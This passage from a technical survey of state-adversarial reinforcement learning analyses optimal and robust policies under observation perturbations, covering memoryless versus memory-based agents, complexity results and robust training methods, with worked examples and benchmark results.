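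No memoryless policy is best from every state. A policy that was would have to match the 100 that always staying earns from S2, so it would have to earn a unit at every step and never leave S2. In this example, the adversary can show any of the three readings there, so the agent would have to stay with certainty on all of them. That means always staying, which earns nothing from S1, where a coin toss would earn 50.

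Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of an optimal policy probably doesn't suit this problem. How much that matters depends on the adversary's limits. If the adversary can confuse only S1 and S2 with each other, there is still no policy that is best from every state, because earning 100 from S2 requires staying whether the agent sees S1 or S2, which traps it in S1. But a policy of moving when the agent sees S1 or S2 and staying when it sees S3 is worth 99.01 from S1, 99 from S2 and 100 from S3. Few designers would give up about 99 units from S1 to gain one more from S2.

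### Why solving each state separately fails

An ordinary solver picks the best action in each state on its own, and the resulting policy is good from everywhere. Han and colleagues study a recursion of this kind for teams of agents. For a single agent it becomes

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

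The right-hand side is a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution. In the loop, the solution is 100 in every state. The maximising policy in S1 moves on every reading, while the one in S2 and S3 stays on every reading. An agent that doesn't know its state can't switch between them, and a memoryless policy can guarantee at most about 60.7 from S1. Han and colleagues explain the failure in general by noting that each state has a maximising policy, but the policies for different states can conflict.

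Li and colleagues use an operator that does keep the agent's choices consistent across states:

$$(\mathcal{C}Q)(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s')} Q\big(s', \arg\max_b Q(\tilde{s},b)\big)\Big].$$

In this operator, the agent takes the action that looks best on its reading, and the adversary chooses the reading for which that action is worst in the true state. The operator isn't a contraction. Li and colleagues prove that if an optimal set of worst-case action-values exists, applying the operator leaves it unchanged. In the loop, the only action-values it leaves unchanged are 1 for the right action in each state and 0 for the wrong one. These are the values of the best undisturbed policy when the adversary makes it choose the wrong action every time, and a coin toss does far better than that policy. A designer who used this operator to search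 for a robust policy here could therefore end up with one that earns nothing.

### The same failures without an adversary

These problems were known before the SA-MDP. In 1994, Singh and colleagues found them for memoryless policies in POMDPs, where no adversary is trying to deceive the agent.

The simplest example has two states that look identical and two actions. In each state, the right action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action gives $-R$ and leaves it where it is. The right action is different in each state. An agent that could see the state would receive $R$ at every step. A deterministic memoryless agent always takes the same action, so at best it is right once and then wrong forever. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin averages zero. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, their returns are 100, −98 and 0 respectively. The gaps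 between these returns grow in proportion to $R$, so there is no limit to how much an agent can gain by randomising, or to how much it can still lose by not seeing the state.

In another example, two states look the same but have different best actions, so no memoryless policy maximises the value of both. Averaging over the states behind each observation doesn't solve the problem either. In a third example, changing the policy at one observation raises the value of a second observation but lowers that of another.

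An adversary can create such conflicts even when each disturbance alone would be harmless. If the loop's sensor might either be truthful or always show the next state, an agent that observes S2 should stay in one case and move in the other, but a memoryless agent can't do both.

### Fixing where the agent starts

One remedy is to stop asking for a policy that is best from every state. Han and colleagues fix the probability distribution of the starting state and maximise the average worst-case value under it. They prove that with finitely many states and actions, some policy achieves this maximum.

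For any one adversary, a small change in the policy's action probabilities causes only a small change in the return, because discounting makes distant steps negligible. The same is true of the lowest return over all deterministic adversaries, since there are finitely many of them. This lowest return is therefore a continuous function of the action probabilities. The possible action probabilities form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum, so some policy maximizes the lowest return.

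In the loop with an unlimited adversary, we need to compare only constant policies, because no other memoryless policy can guarantee more than the best constant one. If the three starting states are equally likely, a constant policy that stays with probability $p$ has an average value of exactly $100(1+p)/3$, so the agent should always stay. If the agent always starts in S1, it should stay with probability about 0.90.

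Whether the agent needs to randomise therefore depends on where it is likely to start. If the agent is equally likely to start in S2 and S3, always staying is best until the probability of starting in S1 exceeds about 33.6%. When that probability is 40%, the best policy stays with probability about 0.97 and earns 64.7, compared with 60 for always staying.

This remedy requires the designer to know the starting distribution, and the resulting policy can earn no reward from some starting states. When the starting states are equally likely, the best policy earns nothing in one run out of three. That might be acceptable to a delivery company but not to a patient who starts in the wrong state.

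Singh and colleagues considered a similar remedy, in which the designer gives each observation a weight and maximises the weighted average of the observations' values. If each weight is the share of time the agent spends on that observation, this is the same as maximising the long-run average reward per step. They preferred to use average reward because, under their assumptions, it doesn't depend on the starting state or the discount factor.

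Those assumptions exclude policies that can get stuck, and the loop shows why that matters. For any $p$ below 1, the agent's long-run average reward is $(1+p)/3$ wherever it starts, which approaches two thirds as $p$ approaches 1. But at $p = 1$, an agent that starts in S1 never leaves, and its average drops to 0. So from S1, no policy is best, because any probability of staying below 1 can be improved by raising it slightly. Han and colleagues' existence result avoids this problem because the discounted return has no such jump.

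### When the ordinary optimal policy is also robust

Limiting the adversary can also ensure that some policy is best from every state. In the intrinsic SA-MDP of Li and colleagues, the adversary can only show the agent states that have the same best action as the true state, so the ordinary optimal policy remains best from every state.

That policy takes an optimal action on every allowed reading, so it earns $V^*(s)$ from every $s$. No policy could earn more, even without an adversary. The policy doesn't need to randomise, and the designer doesn't need to know the agent's starting state.

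Li and colleagues conclude that an agent can be made more robust without performing worse in undisturbed conditions. This conclusion depends entirely on the restriction, and disturbances from real sensors or attackers may not satisfy it.

There is a better argument for their conclusion when the optimal action-values vary smoothly. Suppose that $Q^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, and that the adversary can shift a reading by at most $\epsilon$. Let $a$ be the best action in the true state $s$ and $b$ the best action in the shown state $\tilde{s}$. Then

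$$Q^*(s,b) \;\ge\; Q^*(\tilde{s},b) - L\epsilon \;\ge\; Q^*(\tilde{s},a) - L\epsilon \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a) - 2L\epsilon.$$

The middle step holds because $b$ is the best action in $\tilde{s}$. A false reading may therefore change the action, but the noise disadvantage is at most $2L\epsilon$. Since the total loss is a sum of disadvantages over discounted visits, it is at most

$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

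So even if a false reading changes the agent's action, the ordinary optimal policy's worst-case value is within this amount of the best possible from every state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is $200L\epsilon$, which is useful only if $L\epsilon$ is small compared with the returns.

This makes Li and colleagues' conclusion quite plausible for a task such as steering a robot arm smoothly towards a target, where a small error in the perceived position leads to only a small error in the push. The conclusion is much less plausible when a small difference in the state can mean disaster, as for a car at the edge of a cliff, because $Q^*$ may jump or change very steeply there. Even if such states are rare, an adversary has a strong incentive to steer the agent towards them.

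Both arguments are about the exact optimal policy. A trained neural network only approximates it and may react to small errors that wouldn't affect the exact policy.

### How hard is the best policy to find?

A best policy exists for every starting distribution, but finding it can be very hard, even without an opponent. Littman (1994) showed that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy for a POMDP is NP-hard, even though the observation probabilities are fixed and known. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that the problem is also NP-hard for policies that can randomise. This holds even for a blind agent, which observes nothing and uses the same action probabilities at every step.

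A blind agent's policy is a constant policy, so the result applies directly to an SA-MDP with an unlimited adversary, where the designer has to find the best constant policy.

The proof turns a known hard problem about networks into a decision process. The states are the points of a network in which each point has three neighbours, and each action names a point and sends the agent there. The agent incurs a penalty whenever it names its current point or one of that point's neighbours. Since a blind agent draws every point from the same distribution, its average penalty is a constant plus the probability that two independent draws are the same point or neighbours.

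To keep this probability low, the agent should spread its choices over many points that aren't neighbours. If the largest set of points in which no two are neighbours has $k$ members, the lowest possible probability is $1/k$. For the eight corners of a cube, joined along its edges, $k$ is 4, and the agent should choose with equal probability among four corners that don't share an edge. Finding $k$ for large networks is NP-hard, so finding the best blind policy must be too.

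For a blind agent, the difficulty comes from randomisation. A deterministic blind agent always takes the same action, so the designer can try each action and keep the best. In the cube example, though, such an agent would name the same corner every time, and the probability would be 1 instead of 1/4.

McMahan and colleagues use such proofs to show that finding the best defence against false observations is hard. They start with any POMDP in which each state always produces the same observation, and let the attacker show only that observation. The attacker then has no choice, and finding the best defence is the same as solving the POMDP. So the agent's lack of information makes the problem hard even when the attacker has no choice.

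They state the result for approximately optimal defences too, but the 2001 approximation result they cite for memoryless policies covers only deterministic ones. For randomised policies, they cite Vlassis and colleagues, who proved only that finding the exact optimum is hard and listed approximation as an open question.

Their polynomial-time method for computing the best memoryless defence, which applies when the attacker can't falsify observations, also assumes that the agent sees the true state, that the attacker wants to minimise the agent's return, and that any attacks on rewards involve finitely many possible values. For an attacker that replaces actions, the recursion is

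$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{a^\dagger \in B(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a^\dagger)\big[R(s,a^\dagger,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $B(s,a)$ contains the actions that the attacker may substitute for $a$. The agent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in any other, so the designer can solve the maximisation separately for each state. The agent doesn't need to randomise either, since the attacker sees its action before responding. For example, if an attacker can reverse the agent's action only in S3, the loop's best undisturbed policy is still best from every state, with values of 100, 100 and 99.

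With false observations, the maximisations are no longer separate, because the same observation can come from several true states. In the worst case, the designer has to consider a huge number of combinations.

But NP-hardness describes only the worst case, and some defences are easy to find. In McMahan and colleagues' grid with lava cells, the best defence is a path between the two regions where the attacker can interfere. It earns 3 under the strongest attack, as much as the best policy earns when there is no attack.

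## Does it help the agent to remember what it has seen?

A memoryless agent has to respond the same way every time it gets the same reading. An agent with memory can compare each reading with earlier ones and with its own actions. A false reading that looks plausible on its own may conflict with the others, given how the world can change from one step to the next. For example, if an agent stays where it is in the three-state loop and its reading changes from S1 to S2, at least one of the two readings must be false.

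### When the agent knows the disturbance

An agent that knows the kernel $T$ can keep a belief, a probability for each true state, by using $T$ as the observation model in the POMDP update:

$$b'(s') \propto T(\tilde{s} \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

Suppose the loop's sensor shows the true state with probability 0.9 and each wrong state with probability 0.05. The three starting states are equally likely, and the agent doesn't observe its rewards. If the first reading is S1, the agent is 90% sure it is in S1. It moves, reads S2, and is now 99.4% sure it is in S2. If it then stays and reads S1, its belief in S2 falls only to 94.5%, so it should stay again. A memoryless agent with the usual policy would move, because it uses only the latest reading.

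Remembering even one reading helps. Suppose the agent stays until it reads S1 twice in a row, then moves and starts counting again. Its values are 98.38 from S1, 99.71 from S2 and 99.50 from S3, an average of 99.20. The usual memoryless policy earns 94.85 with this sensor, so the memory cuts the loss from 5.15 to 0.80.

### When the agent doesn't know the disturbance

The belief update requires $T$, and an adversary can choose $T$ after studying the agent. Suppose the agent trusts the sensor above, but an adversary shows the agent S2 whenever it is in S1. After three such readings, the agent is 99.97% sure that it is in S2, so it stays in S1 forever and earns nothing.

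The agent can still use the adversary's limits. Instead of probabilities, it keeps a set $M_t$ of true states that it can't rule out, which *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) calls the belief support. Sun and Zheng, in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, update it by keeping only the states that the agent could have reached and that could have produced the new reading:

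$$M_{t+1} = \{s' : P(s' \mid s,a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t\} \,\cap\, \{s' : \tilde{s}_{t+1} \in B(s')\}.$$

This works very well in the loop when the adversary can report only the true state or the next one. A reading of S1 rules out S2, a reading of S2 rules out S3, and a reading of S3 rules out S1. The agent can therefore use its first reading as follows:

- After S3, it stays forever.
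- After S2, it moves once and then stays forever.
- After S1, it moves twice and then stays forever.

In every case the agent ends up in S2 or S3, where staying is the correct action. It ignores all later readings, so the adversary can't interfere again. The worst-case values are 99.01 from S1 and 99 from the other two states.

No memoryless policy can guarantee an average of more than 66.7 against the same adversary, which can always make the agent at least as likely to stay in S1 as in S2 or S3. The benefit of memory depends heavily on where the agent starts and what the adversary may show:

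| Starting state | Allowed readings | Best memoryless guarantee | Guarantee with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always S1 | Any state | 60.7 | 100 |
| Equally likely | True or next state | 66.7 | At least 99.0 |
| Equally likely | Any state | 66.7 | 66.7 |

In the first case, the agent knows where it is, so it moves once and then stays, whatever it sees. In the last case, the adversary can always show S2, which gives the agent no information. Moving takes each state to a different one, so the three states remain equally likely at every step. Staying then earns an average reward of two thirds of a unit and moving earns one third, so even an agent with memory can do no better than always staying.

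### Robust policies as equilibria

Kaplowitz and colleagues study the general case, in which the agent and the adversary can both use everything they have observed and done. An agent policy is robustly optimal if it maximises the lowest return that any adversary can force. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that, for a fixed distribution of starting states, the agent's robustly optimal policies are exactly its Nash equilibrium policies.

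If the game lasts a finite number of steps, there are finitely many possible plans, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Discounting makes distant steps negligible, so Kaplowitz and colleagues obtain an equilibrium of the infinite game as a limit of equilibria of longer and longer finite games. Therefore, at least one robustly optimal policy exists, and the agent loses nothing if the adversary learns its policy in advance.

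The starting distribution has to be fixed because, even with memory, there may be no policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues had proved this for memoryless agents in 2020 and left the other case open. Kaplowitz and colleagues settle it with the same three-state loop:

1. Always staying guarantees 100 from S3, and a coin toss at every step guarantees 50 from S1. A policy that is best from every state must do at least as well as both.
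2. Suppose the agent starts in S1 and the adversary tells the truth. To earn anything, the agent must at some point have a positive chance of moving, after reading S1 some number of times in a row.
3. Now suppose the agent starts in S3 and the adversary shows S1 that many times. The agent has the same history, so it has the same chance of moving. Moving is wrong in S3, so the agent's expected return is below 100.

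If the adversary can show the agent only the true state or the next one, the rule based on the first reading comes within one unit of the best possible value from every state. If the adversary can show any state, a policy designed for one of the three starting states can guarantee 100 from that state, but no single policy's worst-case values across all three can average more than 66.7. Every policy therefore falls at least 33 units short of 100 from at least one starting state.

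### Computing an equilibrium

To find an equilibrium, Kaplowitz and colleagues adapt a 2023 algorithm by Horák and colleagues for games in which only one player sees the state. That algorithm requires both players to act at the same time, so Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a game with two half-steps per step. Strategies in the two games correspond one to one, so an approximate equilibrium of the new game is an equally good approximation in the original.

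The algorithm, heuristic search value iteration, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the game's value at every belief. At first these are the returns from receiving the lowest or highest possible reward forever, which would be 0 and 100 in the loop. Each search starts from the initial belief and repeats three operations:

1. It solves a small one-stage game at the current belief, using each bound in turn for the value of what follows. The solutions raise the lower bound and reduce the upper bound.
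2. It picks the agent's action and the reading that contribute most to the remaining gap, counting both the size of the gap there and the chance of getting there.
3. It updates the belief for that action and reading, and continues from the new belief until the gap is small enough for that depth.

It updates the bounds again on the way back. The whole process ends when the bounds at the initial belief differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

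The belief updates use the adversary's strategy from the one-stage game in place of $T$. A real adversary may act differently, and then these beliefs will be wrong, but the agent's guaranteed lower bound still holds. The bound comes from an explicit plan that depends only on the agent's readings and actions and earns at least that much against every allowed adversary.

The main obstacle is the number of possible histories. Kaplowitz and colleagues timed the algorithm on random games with four actions:

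| Steps | States | Solving time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 |

They estimate that adding two steps multiplies the computing time by 20 to 30. In the table the factor rises from about 18 to 42, so the estimate looks too low for longer games. Even if the factor stayed at 40, a 20-step game would take thousands of years on the same processor core.

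### Can memory leave the agent worse off?

Kaplowitz and colleagues built a two-step game to show that it can. The agent first chooses A or B. Choosing A leads to state Y or Z with equal probability, and choosing B leads to X or Y. The adversary can report X as X or Y, Y as Y or Z, and Z as Z or X. The agent then chooses again and receives a payoff:

| True state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −2 | 0 |
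| Y | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Z | −2 | −2 | 0 |

An adversary that remembers the first choice can hide the state completely by always reporting Z if the agent chose A and Y if the agent chose B. The agent's best response is B, which gives a reward of 2 or −2 with equal probability, so the value of the game is 0.

A memoryless adversary has to treat Y the same way after either choice. Its best compromise is to report Y truthfully half the time, while always reporting X as Y and Z as Z. If the agent chose A first, it sees Y a quarter of the time, knows the report is true, and earns 2. The other three quarters of the time, its best choice is C, which loses a third of a unit on average. The agent's expected payoff is therefore $\tfrac14 \times 2 - \tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 = 0.25$, and choosing B first gives the same result. Kaplowitz and colleagues conclude that the agent's value falls from 0.25 to 0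 when both sides gain memory.

But 0.25 is what the agent can earn when the adversary has to commit first. The most a memoryless agent can guarantee is 0, by choosing B at the second step whatever it sees. The policy that Kaplowitz and colleagues list for it chooses A first, then A, B or C when it reads X, Y or Z respectively. An adversary that knew this policy could report Y as Z and Z as X, and the agent would average −1.5.

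The agent needs a memory to guarantee 0.25 against a memoryless adversary. It can toss a coin to choose between A and B first, and remember which it chose. After A, it chooses B if it reads Y and C otherwise. After B, it chooses B if it reads Z and A otherwise. The drop from 0.25 to 0 therefore comes from giving the adversary a memory when the agent already has one.

Giving memory to both the agent and the adversary never lowers the return the agent can guarantee. The adversary gains nothing from memory against a memoryless policy, so the agent can keep such a policy with the same guarantee or use its own memory to find a better policy. But preparing for the wrong adversary can hurt the agent. For example, the coin-tossing plan above would average −0.5 against an adversary that remembers the first choice, which is worse than ignoring the readings.

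Memory helped in a test on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent made 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. From the game's standard start, it could play optimally by following a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the game, so false observations could not harm it. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore searched for two starting positions that the adversary could make look like each other, and made them equally likely.

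| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Adversary, both sides with memory | 0.817 |
| Adversary, neither side with memory | 0.759 |

An agent with memory recovered about 59% of the value that the memoryless agent lost to the adversary. The value for two memoryless players is approximate, while the search placed the value with memory between 0.8166 and 0.8169. Solving this game took only two seconds because many of its states were equivalent and could be merged. The result comes from a single pair of starting positions, which the researchers chose because they were easy to confuse, so the size of the gain may not be typical.

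### Agents that estimate the true state

Zhang and colleagues first tried a small grid in which an adversary had repeatedly driven a memoryless agent into a trap. They kept that adversary's strategy fixed and gave the resulting POMDP to a standard solver, which found a controller with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward. For problems too large to solve exactly, designers can train a network to use the history.

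For simulated robots, they used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries a summary of past readings and actions from step to step. The table gives the lowest average reward under any of their attacks. "Adversarial" means they trained the agent against an adversary that was learning at the same time.

| Robot | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, LSTM | Adversarial training, no memory | Adversarial training, LSTM |
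|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

Memory alone made little difference, probably because an agent that sees only true states during training gains little from learning to check its readings against each other. With adversarial training, the LSTM agents did better on all four robots, but rewards varied so much between runs that the gain for HalfCheetah may be due to chance.

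Sun and Zheng make the estimate explicit. Their agent keeps a set $M$ of possible true states and chooses the action with the best worst case,

$$\arg\max_a \min_{s \in M} Q(s,a).$$

The state of a robot or a video game has too many dimensions to compute $M$ exactly. For inputs such as positions, a recurrent network instead turns the history into several guesses at the true state, and these guesses serve as $M$. For images, a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, produces several cleaned-up versions of the current screen. It does this without the history, using only what it has learned about how real screens look.

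Sun and Zheng also tested each half of the method alone, averaging the reward over ten runs under a strong attack:

| Task | Worst-case choice only | State estimate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with continuous positions | −71 | 46 | 176 |
| Pong | −21 | 18.8 | 19.3 |

In the grid, the agent needed both halves of the defence. In Pong, nearly all of the benefit came from cleaning the image. Sun and colleagues later confirmed that diffusion-based defences can handle large amounts of pixel noise, but not realistic pictures of a false scene. Cleaning also helps when nobody is attacking. In *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model against random noise in six simulated robot tasks. Their method earned at least 14% more reward than the methods they compared it with.

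The loop shows a weakness in the worst-case rule. Suppose the agent reads S2 and can't rule out S1. With the undisturbed action-values, staying and moving both have a worst case of 99, so the rule doesn't favor either. If the agent stays and the adversary keeps showing S2, the agent may be stuck in S1 forever. If it moves, it will be in S2 or S3, where it can safely stay. The rule doesn't account for this difference because $Q$ depends on the true state and the action, not on what the agent knows. Sun and Zheng also train the recurrent network on random attacks, which leaves open how well it would hold up against an attacker that deliberately manipulates the agent's estimates.

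### What memory cannot recover

Franzmeyer and colleagues describe a kind of illusory attack that an agent can't detect even with perfect memory, but memory can still limit the damage. The always-next adversary in the loop is such an attack when all starting states are equally likely. Against it, the usual policy earns an average return of 33.3, while the rule based on the first reading earns 99.7 without determining whether there is an adversary.

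An agent that knows a one-to-one disturbance can reverse it. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) studies attackers who prevent this during training by choosing the disturbance at random. The true transition kernel $X$ comes from a known list, but the agent perceives another kernel, $Y$. It knows how likely each $Y$ is for each $X$, and must choose a policy based on $Y$. The attacker can pick a random renaming of the states and use it throughout training, without knowing anything about $X$.

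Lu and colleagues define regret as the expected shortfall from the best policy for the true kernel, taken at the starting state where it is largest. They assume that each kernel has a different optimal policy and that any other policy falls short by more than $\epsilon$. An agent that picked the right policy would thereby have identified the kernel. It must therefore go wrong at least as often as the best possible guesser, whose error probability is $P_e$, so

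$$\text{regret} \ge \epsilon P_e.$$

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives a lower limit on the guesser's errors:

$$H(P_e) + P_e \log |\Omega| \ \ge\ H(X) - I(X;Y).$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of possible kernels, $H$ measures uncertainty, and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much $Y$ reveals about $X$. If there are six equally likely kernels and $Y$ reveals nothing, the inequality implies an error probability of at least 0.63. The actual error probability is 5/6, since the agent can only guess. In an example with three states and two possible kernels, the agent lost 44.3% of its optimal value when the kernel was completely hidden.

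Lu and colleagues' proof that the attack is "invincible" covers only agents that choose a memoryless policy after training and never revise it. Another of their examples has two states and two actions, one that switches the state and one that leaves it unchanged, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The best deterministic memoryless policies have expected values of 4.65 from one state and 5.89 from the other, compared with 8.7 and 9.5 for an agent that knows which action switches the state. If the agent sees the true states after training, it can try an action, remember whether the state changed, and act optimally from then on. This raises the values to 8.3 and 8.8.

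Memory fails to remove a loss only if the readings stay uninformative while the agent is in use. In the belief update, a reading changes the odds between two states only if $T$ gives it different probabilities in those states. Random readings can still be informative. The loop's noisy sensor makes fresh errors at each step, and the agent can largely average them out. The adversary can also destroy information without randomness, by always showing S2. Every row of $T$ is then the same, and an agent with equally likely starting states can't earn more than 66.7 however much it remembers.

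## What do training methods take from this theory, and what do experiments show?

The theory gives exact answers only for processes small enough to write out as a table. For larger problems, such as controlling a robot with a neural network, a designer can take one formula from the theory, estimate its quantities from sampled runs, and build it into an ordinary training algorithm. Methods for training robust agents differ mainly in which formula they start from. To test these methods, researchers attack the trained policy in simulated robot tasks or games. A policy's undisturbed score is its average total reward without an attack, and its attacked score is the lowest average under any attack the researchers tried.

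### A penalty on changes in the policy

According to the total variation bound, a policy can lose little if it acts almost the same way on every allowed reading. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a penalty that they added to the training objective. A robot's policy usually draws its action from a Gaussian distribution. The network, with weights $\theta$, outputs the mean $\mu_\theta(s)$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. The KL divergence between the action distributions on a true and a false reading then depends only on how far the mean moves, and the penalty is

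$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \tfrac12 \sum_s \max_{\tilde s\in B(s)} \big(\mu_\theta(\tilde s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\!\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu_\theta(\tilde s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big),$$

where the sum runs over states from sampled runs. For a one-dimensional action with a standard deviation of 0.5, a false reading that moves the mean by 0.2 adds $\tfrac12 \times 0.2^2/0.5^2 = 0.08$. The designer multiplies the penalty by a weight $\kappa$ and usually has to try several values.

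A gradient search for the worst reading gets stuck if it starts at the true reading, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is therefore zero too. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or used convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on how far the network's output can move within $B(s)$. For agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value, they instead penalised the largest margin by which any other action's estimated value could exceed the right action's on an allowed reading.

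The theorem contains the largest change over all states, while the penalty adds up changes at sampled states, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee a small loss. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed this gap. They also made the correction to the constant described earlier, and their version implies that the worst disturbance costs at most

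$$\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(s)\big],$$

where $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states that the undisturbed agent visits, with later visits discounted. Sampled runs can estimate this average. The constant is as large as before, though, so the bound is still very loose.

The evidence for the penalty therefore comes from experiments. In the 2020 tests, the attacker could change each coordinate of the normalised reading by up to 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d. The table gives undisturbed and attacked scores. "Naive adversarial training" means the researchers attacked the agent during half of its training steps.

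| Robot | Ordinary training | Naive adversarial training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The penalty helped all three robots and raised Humanoid's undisturbed score by a quarter. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per robot, and the penalised agents' median scores under attack were consistently higher. The failure of naive adversarial training is weaker evidence about adversarial training in general, because the attack it used minimised $V(\tilde{s})$, the mistaken objective discussed earlier. The training also seems to have been unstable, since these agents performed badly even without an attack.

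The penalty also worked in Atari games. When an attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, an ordinary Pong agent went from a 21–0 win to a 21–0 loss, while an agent trained with the penalty still won 21–0. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent's score fell from 1,308 to 56, while the score of the agent trained with the penalty fell only from 1,245 to 1,006.

### Training against a learned adversary

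A penalty makes a network less sensitive to its input, but a robust agent may also need a different plan. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In clear weather the narrow bridge is better, but in fog the agent should take the wide one. To learn this, it has to experience what goes wrong when it misjudges its position on the narrow bridge.

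In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the agent alongside the learned adversary described earlier. They froze the agent while the adversary improved in its own decision process, then froze the adversary while the agent improved, and kept alternating. The agent has to learn from the false readings it acted on; it did worse when the researchers trained it on the true states instead.

This process isn't guaranteed to settle, because each side's best choice depends on the other's, and both could keep changing in response indefinitely. Changing each side only slightly at a time makes such a cycle less likely but doesn't rule it out.

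The table gives undisturbed and attacked scores for the median agent of 21. The last column is for alternating training combined with a memory and a penalty.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Penalty alone | Alternating training, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
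| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination had the highest attacked score on every robot. On Ant, most of the gain came from the penalty, since alternating training without it did far worse, even with a memory. On HalfCheetah, the penalty alone halved the undisturbed score, while the combination lowered it much less. Zhang and colleagues also tried heavier penalties without the adversary on Hopper. No weight gave an attacked score as high as alternating training did, and the largest reduced the undisturbed score to 1,436.

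### Learning the worst case without extra runs

Alternating training needs runs for both sides, so it takes about twice as much simulation. The minimising Bellman operator offers a cheaper way. Suppose the program has a record of one step, in which the agent took action $a$ in $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in $s'$. It can move its estimate of the worst-case action-value $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s')} \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid \tilde{s})\, Q(s',a').$$

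A recorded transition remains valid whatever an adversary might have shown the agent in $s$, because the record includes the action taken. The program can search for the worst observation of $s'$ using only the policy and the current estimate of $Q$, so no adversary has to act in the simulator.

Liang and colleagues introduced a worst-case critic (a learned value function) of this kind in 2022. They trained the policy to prefer actions whose worst-case and undisturbed values are both high. Nakanishi and colleagues report that this method greatly reduced the simulation needed. But they failed to get consistent results when they adapted the method to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can reuse steps recorded under older versions of the policy.

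Their 2025 method does work with SAC. It derives the adversary from the agent's action-values, using the symmetry described earlier. In one version, a network imitates the softened worst adversary. In the other, the adversary shows the worst reading with a fixed probability and otherwise picks an allowed reading at random. The recorded steps still have to include the situations a deceived agent ends up in. Disturbing about half of the readings during data collection generally worked well, but on Ant, disturbing all of them made the softened version so pessimistic that its training failed.

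Each cell below gives the undisturbed and attacked scores of the median agent, with eight attacks and twenty runs per attack. The first four columns use SAC. The last column shows alternating training with PPO, which needs fresh runs for every update.

| Robot | Ordinary | Penalty | Softened adversary | Worst-or-random adversary | Alternating training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,082 / 3,504 |
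| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,484 / 1,806 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 3,948 / 2,359 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,719 / 2,757 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 5,433 / 2,408 |

The SAC agents in the table trained for 0.5 to 3 million steps, compared with 10 to 20 million for alternating training. The new method clearly outperformed the penalty on HalfCheetah and Ant but did worse on Walker2d. The study's highest score under attack on Ant, 3,196, came from PPO with the 2020 penalty.

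The Hopper results are a reason for caution about benchmarks, because the choice of learning algorithm mattered far more than any of the defences. Under attack, an undefended SAC agent kept 2,979 of its 3,199 points, while an undefended PPO agent fell to 871.

### Why some methods work better together

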